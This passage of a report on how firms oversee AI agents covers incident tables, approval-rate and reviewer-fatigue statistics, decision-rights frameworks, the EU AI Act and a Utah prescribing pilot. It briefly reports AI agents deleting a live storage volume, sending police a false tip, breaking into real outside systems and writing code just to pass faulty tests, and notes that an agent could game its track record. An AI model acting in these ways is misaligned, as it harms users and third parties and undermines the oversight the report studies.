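The table sorts decisions from these incidents by structure and stakes. The ratings are rough, and the stakes refer to the decision the agent actually made.

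| Decision | Structure | Stakes | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a storage volume to fix a login problem | Clear | Very high, irreversible | The volume was live |
| Quote a price for a metal cube | Clear | Low | The agent did not check the cost |
| Give a customer a discount | Unclear: profit against goodwill | Low, but repeated | The agent gave in to requests |
| Agree a price for January onions | Clear, with an unstated legal limit | Moderate | The contract would have been illegal |
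| Hire a security guard | Unclear | Moderate | The agent lacked authority and offered too little pay |
| Choose a task for a random web page | Unclear | High for outsiders | The agent sent the police a false tip |

Failures occurred in both clear and unclear decisions. By far the most damaging one involved a clear decision. The agent with the vaguest job, running a shop, mostly lost small sums, partly because Anthropic had deliberately given the shop very little to lose. An agent with a vague job and access to a live database could have done just as much damage.

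### What a list of incidents cannot show

An incident shows that a failure is possible and, if the records are good, how it arose. Estimating how often such failures happen also requires a count of the times the same kind of decision went well.

Choosing what to count is hard, even for a company with complete records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers security tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an automatic scan had flagged, and found the same four incidents and no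 others as severe.

The incident rate works out to one per 47,000 transcripts in the first search and one per 120 million in the last, which is more than 2,500 times lower. A firm can't use either rate to predict what its own agent will do. The first search covered only security tests in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet. In the last search, fewer than 2% of transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look, so most of the agents probably had no outside system to break into.

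Public incidents are an even worse sample, because an agent that deletes a database is more newsworthy than one that stops to ask about a login problem. People delete databases too, so a firm choosing between an engineer and an agent needs to know how often each does so.

An incident also can't show whether a reviewer would have caught the bad action, because everyone who reads about it already knows which action that was. A firm could find out by mixing the harmful command with 200 ordinary ones and asking engineers unfamiliar with the incident which they would approve. This test would be easy to run, and the firm would learn far more from it than from another account of the incident.

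### What developers do before and after the agent acts

Software developers have more practice at overseeing agents than almost anyone else. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of whom used agents daily, in the summer of 2025. They found four forms of oversight, two of which take place before the agent does any work.

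Developers begin by setting limits. They write a file of standing instructions, forbid certain actions, or confine the agent to an isolated system. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others left the default settings alone, so the limits varied widely even among experienced users.

They then plan with the agent. They ask it for a design, question and revise that design, and sometimes write the crucial piece of code themselves to show what they mean. They also split the work into small parts that they can test separately. One developer learned to do this after leaving an agent to itself on a larger project. The agent would make an important technical choice, forget it hours later, and choose differently somewhere else. Simon's architects similarly lost track of requirements they had satisfied early on.

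Planning of this kind is a practical way to deal with underspecified instructions, but developers often cannot tell in advance how much the agent needs to be told. Several found themselves explaining the obvious, and at some point explaining the work takes longer than doing it. Developers also have to know what they want before they can explain it, although seeing a draft plan may help them find out.

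Hardly any of the developers watched the agent while it worked, although monitoring looks like an attractive compromise between approving every step and approving none. Small tasks finish quickly, and developers who did notice an agent going wrong found it hard to redirect. One of them would stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again.

The developers mostly described checking the finished work, and how carefully they checked depended on what the code was for. One who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on it. Another, who built prototypes for demonstrations and did not care much about the design, was happy to let the agent "run wild". The prototype was the more open-ended job, so its structure called for closer review, but it got less. These developers therefore seem to decide how much to review based on the stakes more than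 on the structure of the task.

When there is too much to check, developers take shortcuts. Some treat the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it did, and some treat code that passes its tests as correct. The second shortcut can fail, as in Vaid's experiments, where agents wrote code just to get past a faulty test. Asking for a correction adds to the checking, because the agent may also change other parts of the code and the developer has to read it all again.

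Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and people may describe their habits as more careful than they are. The study is good evidence that these forms of oversight exist, but it cannot show how common they are or how many errors each one catches.

### What an approval rate means

When agents act only after approval, firms can easily track the share of requests that people approve. Anthropic puts it at 93% for its coding agent, Claude Code. That high rate does not prove that people click yes without looking.

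Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, five of which are mistakes, and the user rejects seven. The user may have caught all five mistakes and refused two good requests, or may have refused seven good requests and approved every mistake. The 93% approval rate is therefore consistent with a detection rate anywhere from zero to 100%. The approval rate is more informative when the agent makes many mistakes. If 20 of the 100 requests were mistakes, a user who rejected only seven requests must have approved at least 13 mistakes.

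Overseers' attention probably does fade. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents wears down the abilities it requires. A user who has to approve one request after another stops reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and they agree with it more often if they see it before forming their own view.

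Over months, the reviewer may lose skill as well. Mitchell and colleagues take this point from Lisanne Bainbridge, who described it in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine handles by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare emergency that the machine can't handle alone. A buyer who has approved the grocery chain's milk orders for three years may no longer be able to place a good one during a strike.

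This matters for sorting decisions by structure, because people rely on quick, habitual judgment most when decisions are routine. Even a reviewer with a clear standard may then stop applying it. In the earlier worked example, reviewing a clear decision was worth €16.20 when the reviewer caught 60% of errors. If fatigue lowers that rate below about 28% and nothing else changes, the review loses money. A tired reviewer may also spend less time on each order, which lowers the cost, but the firm is then not getting the oversight it thinks it has.

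People also check work differently depending on whether they think a person or an AI produced it. Aquino cites research by Boston Consulting Group and a Boston University professor in which managers were less likely to review a document carefully if they thought an "AI employee" had produced it. But one developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues checked an agent's code more strictly than a person's. The developer was adding to an existing system, where a mistake could spread.

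Mitchell and colleagues suggest several remedies, of which planting known errors is the most useful for measuring how well people review. If the grocery chain slipped 50 bad orders into a buyer's queue over a few months and she caught 20, her detection rate would be about 40%, give or take 14 percentage points. The chain would have to cancel the other 30 before they reached a supplier. They also suggest having reviewers write down their own decision before seeing the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, rotating people between tasks, and having them regularly do the work without AI.

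These safeguards have drawbacks. Planted errors are a form of surveillance, and a buyer who knows about them may look for the chain's tests instead of the agent's mistakes. Users also seem to dislike systems that make them think harder.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan that the person has to keep in mind. This difference is real, but it doesn't prove that people can't adapt. Their position paper draws partly on studies of older kinds of automation and on users' own reports, so we still don't know how quickly people get worse at reviewing today's agents.

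### Twice as much work to review

If fatigue were overwhelming reviewers, software quality should fall when agents make developers much more productive. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied predictions of GPT-4o's choices) followed 802 developers whose output doubled. The share of changes that were later undone did not rise.

This is the best evidence here against the gloomier predictions, because it covers many people doing their normal work. But if output doubles and the share of reverted changes stays the same, the number of reverted changes doubles, and so does the time people spend undoing them. The share also leaves out errors that nobody has noticed. Tired reviewers would let more of these through, and nobody would revert them until they caused trouble. Developers also often repair a flaw with a further change instead of undoing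 the original.

The result does not show whether the reviewers were still catching errors or the agents were making fewer of them. A firm would need to know which before dropping the review. Software is also a favorable case for delegation because developers can test most changes automatically and undo them within minutes, which the grocery chain can't do with a signed lease.

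## The rules firms and lawmakers use to assign oversight

Few firms can test their reviewers before giving an agent a job, as Zalando did, so most need a rule for deciding in advance where people should stay involved. Researchers and lawmakers have written several such rules. Most take into account the stakes of a decision, which the older classifications largely left out, but hardly any are based on measured results.

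### The AI Decision Matrix

In June 2026 the Center for Information Systems Research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT CISR) published the AI Decision Matrix, a guide for managers. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI* sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. A decision is ambiguous if the data supports several reasonable interpretations. It is risky if a mistake would do significant damage, which is often hard to reverse.

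MIT CISR also splits every decision into three activities. Framing means defining the problem, the constraints and how to judge success. Acting means gathering information, comparing options and carrying out the choice. Learning means watching the results, answering for them and improving the system. The table shows who does what in each type of decision.

| Type | Ambiguity | Risk | Framing | Acting | Learning |
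|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | People set the rules in advance | AI | AI, while a process owner watches for patterns |
| Consequential | Low | High | People set the risk tolerance and limits | AI, while people monitor and handle exceptions | A risk owner with authority to change the AI |
| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI together | AI, while people monitor | The people who use the AI |
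| Strategic | High | High | Executives | People, with AI support | Executives |

The examples come from One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that had more than 50 agents in use in early 2026. In a routine case, an agent turns marketers' requests into database queries that select customers for a campaign. The agent cut the time this takes by 60%, but marketing teams still check the selection before a campaign starts.

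The company's consequential decisions include upgrading a customer's plan. Its leaders ruled that it must never get a customer's price wrong, and they use this rule to decide which requests an agent can handle alone. New agents start with small groups of customers. Agents now resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in the company's app.

For exploratory work, agents draft campaign ideas and staff pick the ones that suit the brand. For strategic work, such as balancing demand and capacity in the phone network, an agent recommends how to manage power use, but people lead the decision because it trades reliability against cost and customer experience. Every agent also has a named business owner who answers for its results. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles accounts, while a finance leader in the AI team looked after it day to day.

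The matrix improves on a single scale from routine to strategic because it separates structure from stakes. The grocery chain's milk order would be routine, a large invoice consequential, the shelf of local jams exploratory, and the regional supplier strategic.

In MIT CISR's matrix, "ambiguity" covers both missing facts and unsettled goals, but more data helps only with missing facts. A manager using the matrix should therefore ask what makes a decision ambiguous before choosing a remedy.

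The matrix also leaves out the relative skill of humans and AI, which in experiments predicted the value of human involvement better than task type did. It assigns strategic decisions to executives whether or not they are good at making them.

Decisions can change type, too. One New Zealand's marketing teams are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish, which MIT CISR describes as a move from exploratory to strategic. The company has also let its network agents act on their own readings more often. A firm that classifies an agent's work only at launch will miss such changes, as well as those within a single task, as when the PocketOS agent went from fixing a login to deleting a database.

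MIT CISR based the matrix on about 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. It did not compare the results of firms that use the matrix with those of firms that don't. One New Zealand also approved the material about itself, so its failures are less likely to appear. The 60% figures measure speed and the share of questions resolved, not whether the agents made better or worse decisions than people. MIT CISR suggests that having a person answer every customer would slow the service without necessarily improving it. That is plausible, and the company could check it by sending a random tenth of questions to staff and comparing the rates of wrong prices and repeat complaints.

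### Knowledge, autonomy and track record

Other researchers sort decisions by more than two properties. In the ETH Zurich position paper *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026) consider how regular a problem is, how serious the consequences are, how clear the goal is and how many solutions are possible. They also consider how much relevant knowledge the company has recorded in a form that AI can use, including past data, facts about products, predictions, procedures and norms (rules about what is allowed).

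They argue that industry has focused on past data and procedures and neglected norms. The *AM-Bench* results support this claim, since agents broke unstated limits almost every time.

Marx and colleagues apply their framework to two manufacturing decisions. In the first, a company inspects the paint on car parts. It has thousands of labeled examples, the only options are to accept or reject the part, and a mistake does little harm, so the AI can decide alone. If a new kind of part arrives, the AI still decides but a person checks.

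The other decision is where to build a factory after a geopolitical change. The company has no routine for this, there are many possible sites, and a mistake would be hard to undo. An AI can screen locations and challenge people's reasoning if the company has written down its criteria, but Marx and colleagues doubt it could handle the whole decision.

They rate the goal as clear and measurable in both cases, so goal clarity cannot explain why the AI gets more authority over paint. Because the cases differ in regularity, number of options and stakes, we cannot tell which of the three matters most. In 1971, Gorry and Morton considered factory location largely structured, so researchers can disagree even about a standard example.

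Marx and colleagues also want AI systems to reduce their own authority when they lack the knowledge for a case. This depends on agents recognizing such cases, but in UnderSpecBench they often picked a plausible target and acted on it. A firm could instead use a separate check, such as whether the part number appears in the system's training data.

The supply-chain assessment by Trumpler and colleagues, from July 2026, measures how much autonomy an agent has in practice. Its score is

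w₁I + w₂(1 − C),

where I is the share of tasks that the agent created for itself, C is the share on which it consulted someone, and the two weights add up to 1. Suppose the grocery chain's agent works through 20 tasks, 15 of which it created, and consults the buyer on four. With equal weights, its score is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.8, or about 0.78. If the score was 0.5 last month and nobody decided to give the agent more freedom, the chain should find out what changed.

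A firm cannot tell from the score how much autonomy to allow. In 240 runs of the beer distribution game, a score 0.5 higher was associated with costs about €106 lower for the distributor and €34 higher for the retailer. The estimates for the factory and the wholesaler could easily be due to chance. The simulated user also approved every request, so the experiment could not measure what a competent reviewer would add. The score counts a question that the buyer answers carefully the same as one she approves without reading.

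Google DeepMind's framework, which Tomašev and colleagues published in February 2026, gives the most weight to an agent's record. Under "graduated authority", an agent that has earned little trust has spending caps and needs approval, while one with a strong record works with little intervention. If an agent's record suddenly worsens, software withdraws its permissions.

They would give agents standing permissions for routine, low-stakes, reversible tasks. For high-stakes work, an agent would get only the access the task requires, and only until the task is finished, with a person's approval where appropriate. Such limits might have protected PocketOS's database.

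They also recommend splitting a task until someone can verify each part. This works better for a delivery plan than for choosing a new market, where the directors can check every rent estimate and still disagree about whether to enter.

A track record can also mislead. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks. Ten thousand correct milk orders are little evidence that the same agent should pay large invoices, so a firm needs a separate record for each kind of decision. The researchers proposed their framework without testing it in an experiment.

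| Framework | Goal clarity | Stakes | Agent's track record | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT CISR | Partly, as one form of ambiguity | Yes | Not in the matrix, though One New Zealand tests agents on small groups | Interviews at nine companies |
| Marx and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only to correct an unreliable system | Two worked examples |
| Trumpler and colleagues | No | Only if a firm reflects them in the weights | Record of autonomy, not of results | 240 simulated runs |
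| Tomašev and colleagues | Yes, as subjectivity | Yes, including reversibility | Yes | Conceptual argument |

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, which it identifies mainly by field of use. Annex III lists eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Other systems count as high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, for example as a safety component.

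Of the grocery chain's five decisions, only the hiring shortlist is on the list, because the employment entry covers software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. The supplier and new-market decisions could cost the chain far more, but the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, not a company's money. The list also includes software for some very routine decisions, such as assigning tasks to workers according to their behavior or personal traits, however clear the software's rules are. A firm therefore needs to check the law separately from its own matrix.

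The current wording of the European Commission's *Article 14* ties oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under *Article 26*, companies that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

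These conditions are sensible, but a trained person with a stop button can still miss most errors. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches.

The EU AI Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, with some exceptions for police and border control. If each reviewer misses 40% of false matches and their errors are unrelated, both will miss 16%. A second reviewer helps less if the same blurred photograph misleads them both.

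The Act's exemptions depend partly on task structure. Under Article 6, a system in a listed field is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four limited jobs: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has already completed, looking for patterns in past decisions, or preparing for an assessment. The provider has to document why it thinks an exemption applies. But a system that profiles people is always high-risk, so software that ranks applicants by their predicted performance would not qualify.

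None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that came into force on July 27 postponed them. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and from August 2, 2028 to systems embedded in products.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act suits agents badly. The Act classifies a system by its intended use and treats its risks as fairly stable, but one office agent may check both invoices and job applications. The same agent can also behave differently in different places. Anthropic's shop agent improved at the company's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

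Article 14 partly addresses this criticism by requiring more oversight as autonomy increases. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that many agents don't fall into that category. The PocketOS agent, for instance, was doing ordinary software work, which is not on the list of high-risk uses.

### Loosening review in stages

Utah has a more detailed rule for a single decision. In a state-approved pilot that began on October 5, 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

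The short list limits the damage that can occur before any review. For example, it excludes isotretinoin capsules, a strong acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Later review is also more acceptable for a cream because the patient can stop using it, although a bad reaction may come before the review.

The stages let the state and the company collect evidence as they reduce review. If the physician finds no errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate is probably below 3%, because a 3% rate would produce no errors less than 5% of the time. After 500 patients without an error, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%.

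These limits assume the physician notices every error. If she notices only 60%, the limits rise to about 5% and 1%. The pilot could include planted errors to estimate her detection rate, provided that none reached a patient.

Weekly samples find common errors much faster than rare ones. Suppose the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and 1% of all prescriptions are wrong. Her sample has an 18% chance of including at least one error in any one week and an 87% chance over ten weeks. That delay may be tolerable for a mild cream but not for a drug that could kill someone.

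Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. A renewal is a more structured decision than a first prescription because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. The state has therefore moved toward less structured decisions, but with far fewer drugs to choose from.

A grocery chain could copy this for small refunds and complete all three stages within weeks. It could not do the same for choosing a regional supplier, because it makes that decision once every five years and would need 500 years to reach the hundredth.

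### When the AI has already framed the choice

One test in European data-protection law is whether a person takes part in a decision at all. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is a standard example.

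A firm can still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation after the amendment to the AI Act took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

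This rule gives firms a reason to add a person, but that person may not improve the decision. European data-protection authorities say that a token review does not count, so a recruiter who approves every rejection unread would not satisfy them. Telling a token review from a real one is harder when the recruiter reads the file but sees only what the AI has selected.

The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), by the technology executive Tony Bader, makes this objection to human approval in general. A recruiter gets a shortlist, a credit officer gets a risk score, and a procurement director gets a ranked list of suppliers. Each makes the final choice, but the AI has already filtered the evidence, ordered the options and set a default. Disagreeing takes extra work, so people tend to accept what the AI suggests. Bader offers no data on the size of this effect. However, the argument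 does not depend on approval fatigue, since even an alert recruiter cannot choose an applicant she never sees.

The EU's Court of Justice accepted a version of this argument in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. The score can therefore still fall under Article 22 when a person at the lender is involved in the loan decision.

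One reply is that people should frame the decision themselves, as MIT CISR recommends for strategic decisions. If the grocery chain's directors decide what makes a good shop manager before the agent reads any applications, they have more control than if they only choose from its list. They also have to discuss their goals while they can still change the agent's instructions.

But MIT CISR counts gathering information and evaluating options as part of acting, and it lets AI support acting even in strategic decisions. The directors could therefore write the criteria and still see only the information and options the agent selects. Separating the activities can also be difficult in practice. At One New Zealand, marketing teams sometimes set campaign goals with help from the agents that would later write the content.

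Bader recommends recording what the system ranked, filtered or set as the default, and making it practical for staff to see alternatives and disagree. A firm can also measure the system's influence. Suppose the grocery chain gets 40 applications for a job, the agent shortlists three, and two of the 37 it rejected deserved an interview. If the recruiter also reads five of the rejected applications at random, she has about a 26% chance of finding at least one of the two. If she does this for one job a month with the same numbers, she has a 97% chance of finding at least one wrongly rejected applicant within a year.

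The chain could also hide the agent's ranking and show the recruiter the three shortlisted applicants in random order. If she judges them on their merits, she should choose the agent's top-ranked applicant about as often as she does when she can see the ranking. If she chooses that applicant 70% of the time with the ranking visible and 40% without it, the agent is making much of the decision she signs.
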